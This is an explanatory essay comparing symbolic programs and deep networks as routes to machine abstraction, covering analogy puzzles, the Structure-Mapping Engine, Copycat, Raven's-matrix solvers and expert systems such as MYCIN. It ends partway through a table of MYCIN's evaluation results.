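# Symbolic and Deep-Learning Approaches to Abstraction: What Each Has Delivered and Where Each Breaks Down

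## What is abstraction, and what are the two routes to it?

Abstraction is the ability to take a concept or rule from a few cases and apply it to cases that look different. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field of artificial intelligence (AI) its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, where they set out to discover how machines could "form abstractions and concepts". AI researchers have wanted machines to do this ever since.

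The 1955 Dartmouth proposal for research on artificial intelligence already outlined two routes to abstraction. Its four proposers speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, so that generalising means adding a new word and rules for the sentences that contain it. Under the heading "Neuron Nets", they also asked how hypothetical neurons could be arranged to form concepts. They conceded that nobody had made the first idea precise and that the second had produced only partial results. In a separate two-sentence item on abstraction, they proposed classifying its types and describing how a machine might form them from sensory data.

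The first idea led to symbolic systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules to discrete symbols. The second led to deep networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn as numbers.

### Concepts, abstraction and analogy

A bridge over a river joins two banks separated by water. Without the steel, the water and the traffic, the structure that remains is two sides, a gap, and a way across. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) lists many uses of this structure, including the bridge of a song, bridging the gender gap and a bridge loan. A bridge loan has this structure even though it looks nothing like a bridge. If a family must pay for a new house in May but won't have the money from the old one until August, a short loan covers the months between.

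Here, a concept is what someone knows about a category that lets them recognise its members and reason about them. Someone who has the concept of a bridge can say what would happen to a car that drove across a raised drawbridge, and what lies on each side of a bridge across the gender gap. Abstraction is forming a concept or rule by leaving out surface detail, then applying it to new cases. An analogy maps one situation onto another by matching the roles things play, regardless of what they look like. For example, if a loan bridges the months from May to August, May and August correspond to the banks of a river, the months between them to the river, and the loan to the bridge's span. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a symbolic program from the 1980s, searches for such mappings between logical descriptions.

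In Mitchell's view, analogy drives abstraction, since people extend "bridge" to loans by mapping the old situation onto the new one. Psychologists sometimes draw finer distinctions. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) adopts a scheme in which "abstraction" means getting from instances to a general schema, "extension" means using the schema in further situations, and "analogy" means adapting it to a new context. The broader usage is more common in AI, but the finer one helps show that a machine can do one part and not another. For example, a program can apply a rule flawlessly without having found the rule itself.

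### Symbols, rules and variable binding

A symbol is a discrete token such as a word, a letter or a digit. Two symbols are either the same or different. A symbol's appearance doesn't affect how a program processes it, so replacing the word "parent" with "G17" throughout a program would not change how the program runs.

Rules connect symbols. A simple example is the rule that if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The letters are variables, abstract roles that particular people can fill. Variable binding means temporarily assigning a particular value to a variable, so X can stand for Ada in one use of the rule and for Tom in the next. Variable binding gives a symbolic system its power to abstract. Because the rule contains variables instead of names, it works for people its author never heard of.

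Ordinary computers bind a variable to a value by using the variable as the address of the place in memory where the value is stored. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses a chain of assignments as its test case, such as k = 2, j = k, w = j. Following w to j, then j to k, then k to 2 gives the value of w. If the first assignment is changed to k = 7, the same steps give 7, because the procedure doesn't depend on the particular number.

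### Networks, weights and vectors

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each link has a weight that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and the total determines its own activation. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this basic idea has not changed since the beginning. A deep network stacks many layers of units. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, and turns it into another. For a photograph, the first vector holds brightness values, and the last might hold a score for every possible label.

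A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights of an ordinary deep network. The weights start out arbitrary. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers, and what it has learned about bridges or grammar is spread across the weights. A large language model is a network trained this way on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), typically over trillions of tokens. Most use a design called the transformer, in which the computation at one position in a text can draw on information from other positions.

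Unlike symbols, vectors can be more or less alike, which suits them to categories with blurred boundaries, such as cups and bowls. They are less suited to representing structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], adding them gives [2.6, 1.5] for "dogs jump". But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, which doesn't show who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network ties each item to its role.

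One answer, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is to give the roles vectors too. Write the letters as numbers, A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, and let the first position be (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Multiply each letter by its position, then add:

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

The two orders now differ, and anyone who knows the role vectors can recover the letters. The general version works the same way, but letters and positions both have long vectors, and the method multiplies every number in the letter's vector by every number in the position's vector. So vectors can carry the kind of structure people associate with symbols. In experiments, McCoy and colleagues found signs that many networks learn to use vectors this way without being designed to.

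### Who supplies the knowledge, and what form it takes

Accounts of the two routes usually combine two distinctions: whether people write the knowledge or a program learns it, and whether the knowledge takes the form of discrete symbols or of vectors and weights. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a spectrum with symbolic AI at one end, where people write all facts and skills as code, and neural AI at the other, where a network with little built-in knowledge fits itself to data. This spectrum describes the typical cases fairly, but all four combinations of the two distinctions exist.

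| | Discrete symbols | Vectors and weights |
|---|---|---|
| **People write it** | Soybean-disease rules from plant pathologists' own accounts | A transformer with 10 hand-set parameters that adds ten-digit numbers |
| **A program learns it** | Soybean-disease rules induced from a few hundred diagnoses | A transformer with 62 trained parameters that adds ten-digit numbers |

Both soybean examples come from one system. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes its two separate sets of rules for 17 diseases. The researchers wrote one set by asking plant pathologists how they make a diagnosis. The rule for downy mildew has seven main signs, including abnormal leaves and mildew on the underside, which together carry 80 per cent of the weight, and two confirming signs, which carry the rest. A plant with six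 of the main signs and one of the confirming ones scores 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.79, so symbolic rules need not be all-or-nothing. For the other set, a learning program worked out general conditions from a few hundred diagnoses that pathologists had made. Its rule for purple seed stain is as easy to read as one written by a person. It has two alternatives, the second of which is normal leaves together with abnormal seeds of normal size.

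Small transformers that add numbers show that vector-based systems can also be either built by hand or trained. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos keeps a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 random sums. Entrants may work out the weights analytically or use a general-purpose training method to find them. The code around the network must contain nothing specific to addition, so the network itself has to line up the digits and carry. The best hand-set entry has 10 parameters and the best trained entry has 62, and both get every test sum right. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that translates human-readable programs into transformer weights, so people don't have to devise the weights afresh for each task.

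Keeping the two questions apart clarifies the usual complaints about each route. Mitchell objects that symbolic systems depend on people to create and structure a great deal of knowledge. This objection applies to rules written by hand. Induced rules partly escape it, though in the soybean case people still chose the vocabulary of leaf spots and seed colours in which the program had to phrase its rules. Mitchell also objects that logical notation forces situations into rigid categories of object, attribute and relation. This objection concerns the form of the rules, so learning them does not remove it. Deep networks' need for large amounts of data likewise comes from the learning, since the hand-set adder needed no examples.

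### The puzzles researchers use

Everyday concepts, such as bridges, make poor test material because nobody can say exactly what a solver already knows about them. Much of the research therefore uses small artificial puzzles, and three formats are common.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies, puzzles in which one string changes and the solver must change another "in the same way". If abc changes to abd, the usual answer for pqrs is pqrt, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. In the more interesting variants, the solver has to adapt this rule. The natural answer for ppqqrrss is ppqqrrtt rather than ppqqrrst, because a pair of letters now plays the role that a single letter played before. For xyz, no letter follows z, so the solver has to decide which part of the rule to give up.

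John Raven created Raven's matrices in the 1930s as a non-verbal intelligence test. The solver sees a 3 by 3 grid of figures with the last one missing and picks the figure that completes it, commonly from eight candidates. Suppose the top row holds one circle, two circles and three circles, and the middle row one square, two squares and three squares. If the bottom row begins with one triangle and two triangles, the missing figure is three triangles. One rule keeps the shape constant along each row, and another raises the number by one. Harder items combine more rules and also vary colour, size and position.

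The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, who released it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must find the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, Mitchell gives a sample rule: squares of one colour go to the right, squares of the other colour to the left. With R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells, a miniature puzzle of that kind looks like this:

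```
Example 1    . R . B    becomes    B . . R
Example 2    . B B .    becomes    B B . .
Example 3    R . . .    becomes    . . . R
Test         . R R B    becomes    ?
```

The answer is B . R R. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver has to produce the whole output grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solver gets two attempts and no partial credit. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the notion of an object, simple counting and basic geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is far too few to train an ordinary network from scratch.

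ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original corpus. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but typically combines several rules in one puzzle and is hard to solve by brute-force search. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the paired grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the benchmark's annual competition, lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities that this version newly tests.

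### Transfer, and why familiar material settles little

A system that learns has a training distribution, the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which its examples came. Success on cases that differ in kind from those examples is out-of-distribution transfer. The phrase covers several quite different demands. Imagine a network that has practised letter-string puzzles:

| Kind of transfer | In training | In the test |
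|---|---|---|
| New values | The last letter moves on by one, two or three places | It moves on by six |
| New combinations | The first letter doubles, or the last letter moves on | The last letter doubles |
| Greater length | Strings of three to five letters | Strings of twenty |
| New symbols | The ordinary alphabet | Invented signs, with their order given |
| New domain | Letters | Rows of coloured blocks |

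Success in one row of this table does not guarantee success in the others. A network may handle new combinations of familiar parts (compositional generalisation) and still fail on long strings. As Ilievski and colleagues explain, the standard guarantees of learning theory assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and no general guarantee exists when they do not.

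Testing within the distribution is easier, and a good score there is worth having, but it cannot distinguish abstraction from memory. A program that has stored every practice string with its answer will score 100 per cent on those strings, and so will a program that replaces the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet.

Researchers usually test a network on examples held back from training. This rules out pure look-up but little else. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained a network on chains of assignments. Partway through training it was right on 56 per cent of test programs it had never seen, up from about 12 per cent when it was still guessing among digits. It was mostly answering with a number from the first or second line, where the program that generated the data tended to put the right one. Researchers call such a regularity a shortcut. The network learned to trace the assignments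 only much later in training, and its accuracy then rose above 99.9 per cent.

This precaution may fail with large language models, because their training text is so broad that outsiders often cannot tell what it contained. Ilievski and colleagues cite a comparison in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones, and they attribute the gap to test material that had leaked into the training data. Explaining a bridge loan is a weak test for the same reason. A chatbot can do it well, but such explanations are all over the web, so we cannot tell from the answer whether the model made the mapping itself or found it in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues therefore ask for tasks that differ enough from the training data and put people and machines on a roughly equal footing.

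The second condition matters because failure is ambiguous too. People lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and linguists have long attributed this to limited memory rather than ignorance of the grammar. Similarly, it may be wrong to conclude that a network hasn't learned a rule just because it fails on long inputs, at least before examining its internal workings.

A system's size can sometimes rule out memorisation when its test score can't. The trained adder has only 62 parameters, too few to store the sums of all 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so it must have learned some compact procedure. The same argument is much weaker for a language model with billions of parameters, which can memorise a great deal. Even for the adder, a perfect score on numbers with up to ten digits doesn't show whether the procedure would work on eleven.

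## How does a hand-built program find an analogy?

The Structure-Mapping Engine and Copycat both grew out of research in the 1980s, but they find analogies differently. The Structure-Mapping Engine aligns two finished descriptions, whereas Copycat, which solves letter-string analogies, builds its descriptions while it aligns them. Their designers disagree about which procedure better models human thought. Much of the disagreement is about how much of an analogy the people who write a program's input have already found.

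### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed structure-mapping theory in the early 1980s to describe how people interpret analogies. Suppose water flows from a beaker through a pipe to a vial, and heat flows from hot coffee along a bar to an ice cube. The useful analogy pairs the coffee with the beaker, the ice cube with the vial and the heat with the water, because these things play the same roles in the two flows. Pairing the coffee with the water because both are liquids does not help explain the heat flow. According to the theory, an analogy carries over a system of relations.

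*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program that implements the theory. The paper divides analogy into three stages: retrieving a similar situation from memory, mapping it onto the present one, and judging whether the result is true and useful. The program does the mapping and scores each mapping on its structure alone. A person or another program has to choose the two situations and describe them.

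The descriptions consist of logical statements. An attribute describes one thing, as in liquid(coffee). A function picks out a quantity, such as mass(sun). A relation links two or more things, which can themselves be statements. For example, "cause" can link the statement that one pressure is greater than another to the statement that water flows. Relations between statements are called higher-order relations, and they matter most in Gentner's theory. Its systematicity principle holds that people prefer to carry over facts connected by higher-order relations rather than separate facts. The water analogy therefore keeps the difference in pressure, which causes the flow, and drops the fact that the beaker is wider than the vial.

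### The solar system and the atom

Ernest Rutherford's model of the hydrogen atom compared the electron to a planet and the nucleus to the sun. Slightly reworded, the main statements that Falkenhainer and colleagues gave the engine were these:

```
Solar system
  greater( mass(sun), mass(planet) )
  greater( temperature(sun), temperature(planet) )
  attracts( sun, planet )
  revolves-around( planet, sun )
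  cause( [greater mass AND attraction], [revolving] )
  cause( gravity( mass(sun), mass(planet) ), [attraction] )

Atom
  greater( mass(nucleus), mass(electron) )
  attracts( nucleus, electron )
  revolves-around( electron, nucleus )
  cause( opposite-sign( charge(nucleus), charge(electron) ), [attraction] )
```

The engine first looks for possible pairs, one at a time. Its match rules pair two relations only if they have the same name, then pair the items in corresponding places inside them. Since "attracts" appears on both sides, the sun pairs with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The two "revolves-around" statements give the same pairs of objects. Functions can pair even if their names differ, so when two "greater" statements match, temperature(sun) can pair with mass(nucleus). The rules also pair any mass with any other mass, which produces an unhelpful match between the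 sun and the electron.

The "cause" statements also share a name, but gravity has no counterpart in the atom's description, which has opposite charges instead. The engine discards any pair of statements whose parts cannot also be paired.

Next, the engine combines the surviving pairs into the largest mappings it can make without breaking two conditions. Each item may correspond to only one item on the other side, and if two statements correspond, so must their parts. Three mappings result here:

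| Mapping | What it pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The mass differences, the attractions and the revolving; sun with nucleus, planet with electron | 6.03 |
| Temperature | The temperature difference with the mass difference; the same objects | 4.04 |
| Crossed | The sun's mass with the electron's, the planet's mass with the nucleus's | 1.87 |

The engine then uses each mapping to generate possible inferences. In the solar system description, a causal statement links the mass difference and the attraction to the planet's revolution around the sun. The atom's description contains the three corresponding facts but no causal statement linking them. The engine copies the statement across and substitutes the corresponding objects, which produces the new claim that the electron revolves around the nucleus because the nucleus is heavier and the two attract each other.

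Falkenhainer and colleagues call such an inference a surmise, which other programs have to check because the engine contains no physics that could rule out a false one. They mention only the inference about revolving, but the procedure they describe would also copy over the statement about gravity. The engine would then infer that gravity is a cause of the attraction between nucleus and electron, when the attraction that matters is electrical.

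The scores come from weights attached to each pair. Two relations with the same name get 0.5, and two functions with the same name get 0.2. A pair gets another 0.4 if its parts can match, and relations get another 0.3 if they are nested equally deeply. The engine pools two weights a and b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so the pair of mass differences scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79. Each pair then passes 80 per cent of its score down to the pairs inside it. All the matching structure above a pair therefore raises its score, which is how the scoring favours systematicity.

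In the crossed mapping, no matching relation sits above the two pairs of masses, so each pair scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 and passes 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416 down to the objects. The total is 2 × 0.52 + 2 × 0.416, or about 1.87. In the standard mapping, the three pairs of relations score about 0.8 each and the two pairs of masses score 0.82 each. The two pairs of objects score 0.98 each because they gain support from every relation they appear in. The total is about 6.

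The temperature mapping loses mainly because nothing else in the description depends on temperature. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that the result would reverse if someone used the solar system to explain a home heating system.

### What the engine can do with a good description

The example works partly because the same people wrote both descriptions and used the same words in each. If the atom's description had said "pulls" instead of "attracts", the program would not have found the match.

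The strict rule about names helps prevent nonsensical results. When Falkenhainer and colleagues dropped it and let anything match anything in the comparison of water and heat, the number of candidate pairs rose from 14 to 74, and the engine produced the claim that the coffee's being liquid was greater than the ice cube's diameter. They were also exploring a compromise in which two relations with different names could match if they were close together in a hierarchy of meanings.

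With suitable descriptions, the inferences can amount to a whole theory. PHINEAS, a learning program that used the engine, had a model of how liquids flow but none of how heat flows. The researchers gave it a record of a hot horseshoe cooling in water. PHINEAS matched this with an earlier record of water running from a beaker to a vial, in which one quantity also fell and another rose until they were equal. It then ran the engine again to carry over the explanation, producing a model in which heat flows at a rate proportional to the temperature difference. The liquid model also required a pipe, and nothing in the horseshoe record corresponded to one, so the engine added a hypothetical object for it. PHINEAS later used its knowledge of paths to infer that physical contact could fill that role.

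Falkenhainer and colleagues also compared the engine with people, using five sets of short stories. In one set, a hawk called Karla survives a hunter's badly made arrows, offers him some of her feathers and wins a promise that he will not shoot at hawks again. One comparison story has the same plot, but with two countries, missiles and computers. Another has an eagle, a sportsman and feathers, but a different plot, in which the eagle dies. Using its analogy rules, the engine scored the story about countries 22.4 and the story about the eagle 16.8, and people also judged analogies like the former to be sounder. When the engine counted only surface features, the eagle story scored higher, 7.7 to 6.4. People, too, are more easily reminded of stories that share surface features than of stories that share a plot. The sample is small, but the program reproduced both human tendencies, using a different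 fixed set of rules for each.

The engine does poorly on long lists of unconnected facts. It could not match descriptions of American League and National League baseball within hours, because the descriptions were separate statements about each player. In another case, adding more structure to a description cut the running time from 53 minutes to 34 seconds. The engine's performance therefore depends heavily on how well someone has organised its input.

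### Copycat

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat to model how people form a description, using letter strings only as a convenient test case. Mitchell explains that the program treats analogy as a kind of perception, in which existing concepts shape what someone sees and what they see activates further concepts. Copycat has four parts.

The concept network holds everything the program starts with, including concepts such as "successor", "predecessor" and "letter group". Links between concepts represent how close they are in meaning, and these distances change during a run. The workspace holds the letter strings and the structures the program has built on them so far. Small pieces of code called agents build these structures. One agent might mark b as the successor of a, another might group two identical letters, and another might link a letter in one string to a letter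 in the other. Agents compete, and some break up what others have built. A number called the temperature measures how poorly the current structures fit together. When it is high, the agents act more or less at random. As the structures become more coherent, the temperature falls and the agents' choices become more predictable.

When an agent finds an example of a concept, that concept becomes more active. This activity spreads to neighbouring concepts, and the program sends out agents to look for more examples of the active concepts. A few chance discoveries can therefore steer the rest of a run.

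Suppose abc changes to abd, and the program has to change xyz in the same way. A run could go as follows:

1. The temperature starts high. Agents find that b follows a and c follows b, and that xyz has the same pattern. "Successor" becomes active.
2. Agents compare abc with abd and build a rule: replace the last letter with its successor.
3. Agents link the strings in the obvious way, a to x, b to y and c to z. The rule now calls for the successor of z, which does not exist.
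4. Agents break up some of these links and try others. One links a to z, because a is the first letter of the alphabet and z is the last. This activates the concept "opposite".
5. With "opposite" active, "successor" can give way to "predecessor", and "last" to "first". The rule becomes: replace the first letter with its predecessor. The program answers wyz.

Replacing one concept with a related one is what Hofstadter calls a conceptual slippage. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) use this same puzzle to explain the idea in *ARCANA*, and have since built a method of prompting language models around it. The two slippages in the last step must happen together. If only "successor" slipped, the rule would replace the last letter with its predecessor and give xyy, which is a weak answer. In wyz, everything is reversed consistently. The string abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and changes at its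 right end, while xyz finishes at the end of the alphabet and changes at its left end.

Slippage also explains the answer ppqqrrtt for ppqqrrss, where "letter" slips to "letter group". Because the agents act partly by chance, different runs on the same puzzle can produce different answers. A run that ends with the rule "replace the last letter with d" gives xyd.

The Structure-Mapping Engine's standard rules cannot pair "successor" with "predecessor" because the names differ. Copycat can, but only when something in the puzzle makes the swap reasonable. Its flexibility is limited by its concept network, which Hofstadter and Mitchell built by hand, including the links that make slippage possible. Mitchell acknowledges that Copycat adapts concepts it already has and does not learn new ones, that it receives both situations ready for comparison, and that its design and tuning are complicated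 and somewhat ad hoc. In a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) adds that critics might object that a designer also codes the agents in advance.

### Structure mapping on an intelligence test

Both programs are best known for examples their designers chose. Raven's matrices are a more demanding test, because psychologists wrote the puzzles for people and there are published norms for how well people do on them. In *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, Lovett and Forbus (2017) combined the Structure-Mapping Engine with CogSketch, a program that describes drawings using relations such as "inside" and "right of". Their system solved 56 of the 60 problems in the Standard Progressive Matrices, one of the main versions of the test.

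A puzzle's top row might show an arrow to the left of a circle, then inside it, then to its right, with the arrow turning 90 degrees each time. CogSketch and the system's own routines describe each picture. The Structure-Mapping Engine compares neighbouring pictures, and the system records the differences as a pattern in which one object moves from left to right across another while turning. The system does the same for the middle row, then uses the engine to compare the two patterns. If they are similar enough, it applies what they share to the bottom row. If that row contains a rectangle and a trapezoid, the engine matches the rectangle with the arrow. The system then infers that the missing picture has the rectangle to the right of the trapezoid, turned another 90 degrees, and looks for the closest answer.

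If the two rows' patterns don't match, the system describes the rows in another way. For example, each row might contain a circle, a square and a diamond in a different order. One row changes from circle to square where the next changes from diamond to circle, so the patterns don't match. The system then lists the shapes in each row, and the two lists match.

The system can also redraw the boundaries between objects. Suppose one picture shows a square with an X inside it and the next shows an hourglass. The whole shapes have little in common, but the square and the hourglass share their top and bottom edges, so the system breaks all the shapes into separate lines and compares those. It then regroups the lines that match and finds that the first picture contains the same hourglass, plus two vertical lines.

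By the 1993 norms, 56 correct answers put the system at the 75th percentile of American adults. Lovett and Forbus also gave the 36 harder problems to students at Northwestern University. The 40 students in the analysis averaged 30 correct answers, and the system solved 32. Its four failures were among the six hardest problems for people in the norms. Two require searching for unusual features, such as the number of edges in a shape. One requires regrouping lines in a way that the system's rules didn't trigger. The last requires subtracting the number of loops inside a shape from the number outside it, and Lovett and Forbus counted it as a failure without running it.

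They also asked why some puzzles are harder than others. They disabled parts of the system one at a time to see which operations each puzzle needed. Four factors, including the need to regroup lines and the number of changes to keep track of, accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in difficulty across 31 puzzles. They chose these four after trying two other sets of factors on the same puzzles, so the figure probably overstates the model's fit somewhat. It is still better evidence that the program resembles human reasoning than the score alone, because a program could get the same score by very different means.

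The researchers did much of the work in advance. They redrew every problem in PowerPoint, generally with one shape for each object, so the system did not have to separate the objects itself. They tried to divide the pictures consistently, using psychologists' principles of how people group lines. They also marked out the cells of each grid and, on one problem, replaced dashed lines with grey ones because CogSketch could not recognise dashes. They specified the vocabulary of shapes and relations, the four types of pattern the system could look for, and the order in which it tried them. They also wrote a special routine for the simplest problems, which ask only for the missing piece of a repeating texture.

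Lovett and Forbus had used nearly the same descriptions for two other kinds of visual puzzle, which makes it less likely that they tailored the vocabulary to Raven's matrices. But some choices do fit the test closely. One rule is based on the assumption that objects do not also change shape in puzzles that require comparing the first and last pictures in a row. This holds for the Standard Progressive Matrices, though Lovett and Forbus say it may not hold elsewhere. They did not attempt the Advanced Progressive Matrices, where many more problems depend on features that are hard to spot.

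*A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* describes a program that transforms images directly, for example by rotating or combining them, instead of using relational descriptions. It solves between 33 and 38 of the same 60 problems. According to Lovett and Forbus, it fails on puzzles that people find fairly easy, such as those in which each row contains the same three shapes in a different order. A related program that compares small parts of images solved 50. A program can therefore score well without symbolic descriptions, though the system that used them did best and needed no training examples.

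### Can describing be separated from mapping?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argue that AI researchers have ignored a central part of thought by starting from descriptions written by hand. People face a mass of detail and have to work out which parts matter. A program that receives only the relevant facts, already sorted into objects and relations, skips this step. Chalmers and colleagues also hold that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, because what counts as a good description of something depends on what it is being compared with. On their view, researchers could not fill the gap later by adding a separate module to supply the descriptions.

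Mitchell gives the example of Joe Biden calling himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders. To compare this with the Golden Gate Bridge, a program needs both in logical form. Someone might represent the Golden Gate as an object, or as a relation among three things, the structure, San Francisco and Marin County. They might represent Biden's bridge as a relation between two things, Biden and the future generation. The three-part relation would not match the two-part one, so the analogy would fail because of a choice made before the comparison began. Someone who knew the comparison in advance would choose forms that match, but would then have found much of the analogy themselves.

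The story of the two countries shows how easily this can happen. In the English version, the missiles were badly aimed, but in the statements that Falkenhainer and colleagues gave the engine, the attack fails because the missiles do not use the other country's supercomputer. That exactly matches the hunter's attack, which fails because his weapon has no feathers. This is a reasonable reading of the story, but a person supplied it, and the match depends on it as one of its causal links.

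Falkenhainer and colleagues knew that they could bias the results in this way, so they used the same match rules throughout and a standard vocabulary for all the stories. They also tested the engine on descriptions that other programs had produced while simulating physical processes. In one comparison of water and heat, the engine produced fewer spurious mappings from these descriptions than from many that people had written. So the engine does not need someone to write each description with a particular analogy in mind. But people had designed the simulators' vocabulary, and physical processes are unusually easy to divide into quantities and causes.

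Gentner, Forbus and their colleagues also defend the separation on psychological grounds. If the same mapping process works on many kinds of material, it makes sense to study it apart from the processes that produce the material. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) report that one-to-one mapping and systematicity appear in a surprisingly broad range of tasks, from visual perception to conceptual change, although comparison is much faster in perception than in a task such as debate. This supports the idea of a common mapping process, but it does not settle whether mapping begins only after the description is finished.

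Lovett and Forbus argue that their system shows perception, mapping and redescription working in sequence on a large set of problems. They criticise Copycat and related programs for working only in tiny domains, rarely reaching some of their most interesting answers, and lacking psychological support.

Their own system goes some way towards Copycat, however, because a poor match can make it split shapes apart or describe a whole row differently. The remaining disagreement is about whether a program can describe, compare and revise in separate stages, or has to do all three at once in many small steps. Separate stages are clearly enough for Raven's matrices. This counts against the claim that describing and mapping are inseparable in principle, at least where people have already outlined the objects and chosen the relations. It doesn't help with Mitchell's bridges, where the difficulty is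 deciding what the objects and relations are.

Copycat's successes show that a program can solve letter-string puzzles by mixing the two processes, but they don't show that a program that kept them separate would fail. Copycat also receives letters as discrete symbols rather than starting from raw perception, and its designers supplied the order of the alphabet and the concept of an opposite.

Chalmers and colleagues' other objection, to hand-written descriptions, holds up better and also applies to Copycat. A high score on an analogy is hard to interpret unless we know who chose the concepts in the description and whether they already had the answer in mind.

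## Where do hand-written rules hold, and why do they fail outside their domain?

Hand-written rules work best on problems like arithmetic. A program needs only the digits of the numbers there, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the description of the problem.

To add 478 and 356, we start on the right. 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The last column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 834. The same rule, with the digits and the carry as variables, covers every column. We add the two digits and the carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry the rest. The total is never more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1, and only 200 combinations of digits and carry are possible.

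We can prove that the procedure works for numbers of any length. After k columns, the numbers formed by the last k digits of each input should add up to the number written so far plus the carry times 10ᵏ. In the example, after two columns, 78 + 56 = 34 + 1 × 100. This equality holds at the start, when everything is zero. Each new column preserves it, because the rule only splits the column's total into a digit to write and ten times a carry. The equality therefore holds after any number of columns. Tests of the small trained adder could not establish that it works for every length.

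The guarantee has two conditions. The input must be encoded correctly, so a letter O typed in place of a zero makes the sum wrong. The rule must also apply to the problem. If someone uses column addition to find the time 30 minutes after 1:45, they get 1:75. Every column follows the rule, but the correct answer is 2:15, and nothing in the procedure can detect the mistake.

### Proof checkers, solvers and computer algebra

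Three kinds of symbolic software meet these conditions so well that mathematicians and engineers rely on them every day.

A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. If the checker's core is correct, any proof it accepts is valid, whether a person or a neural network wrote it. It cannot check whether the theorem matches what its author meant to state.

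A satisfiability solver takes a list of constraints on variables that can be true or false, such as "Ada teaches at nine on Monday". It either finds values that meet all the constraints or shows that none exist. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Solvers can run out of time, because each added variable doubles the number of possible combinations.

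Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas exactly. For example, they can find that the derivative of x² sin x is 2x sin x + x² cos x. Here too a rule's conditions matter. Many systems simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, which is right except at x = 1, where the original formula is undefined.

These programs apply general rules to new cases, which is one part of abstraction, but people found the rules and put each problem into symbols.

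### MYCIN

Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), written by its developers, describes a system with about 450 rules, another 1,000 facts in tables and a fixed list of 120 organisms. For each organism, MYCIN looked for rules that could count as evidence, then asked the doctor for the facts those rules required. Each rule had a number indicating how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion.

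In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a doctor who did not know how the program worked. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients each supplied a prescription. Eight outside experts rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

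| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) |
| Treatment the patients actually received | 46 (57.5%) |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) |

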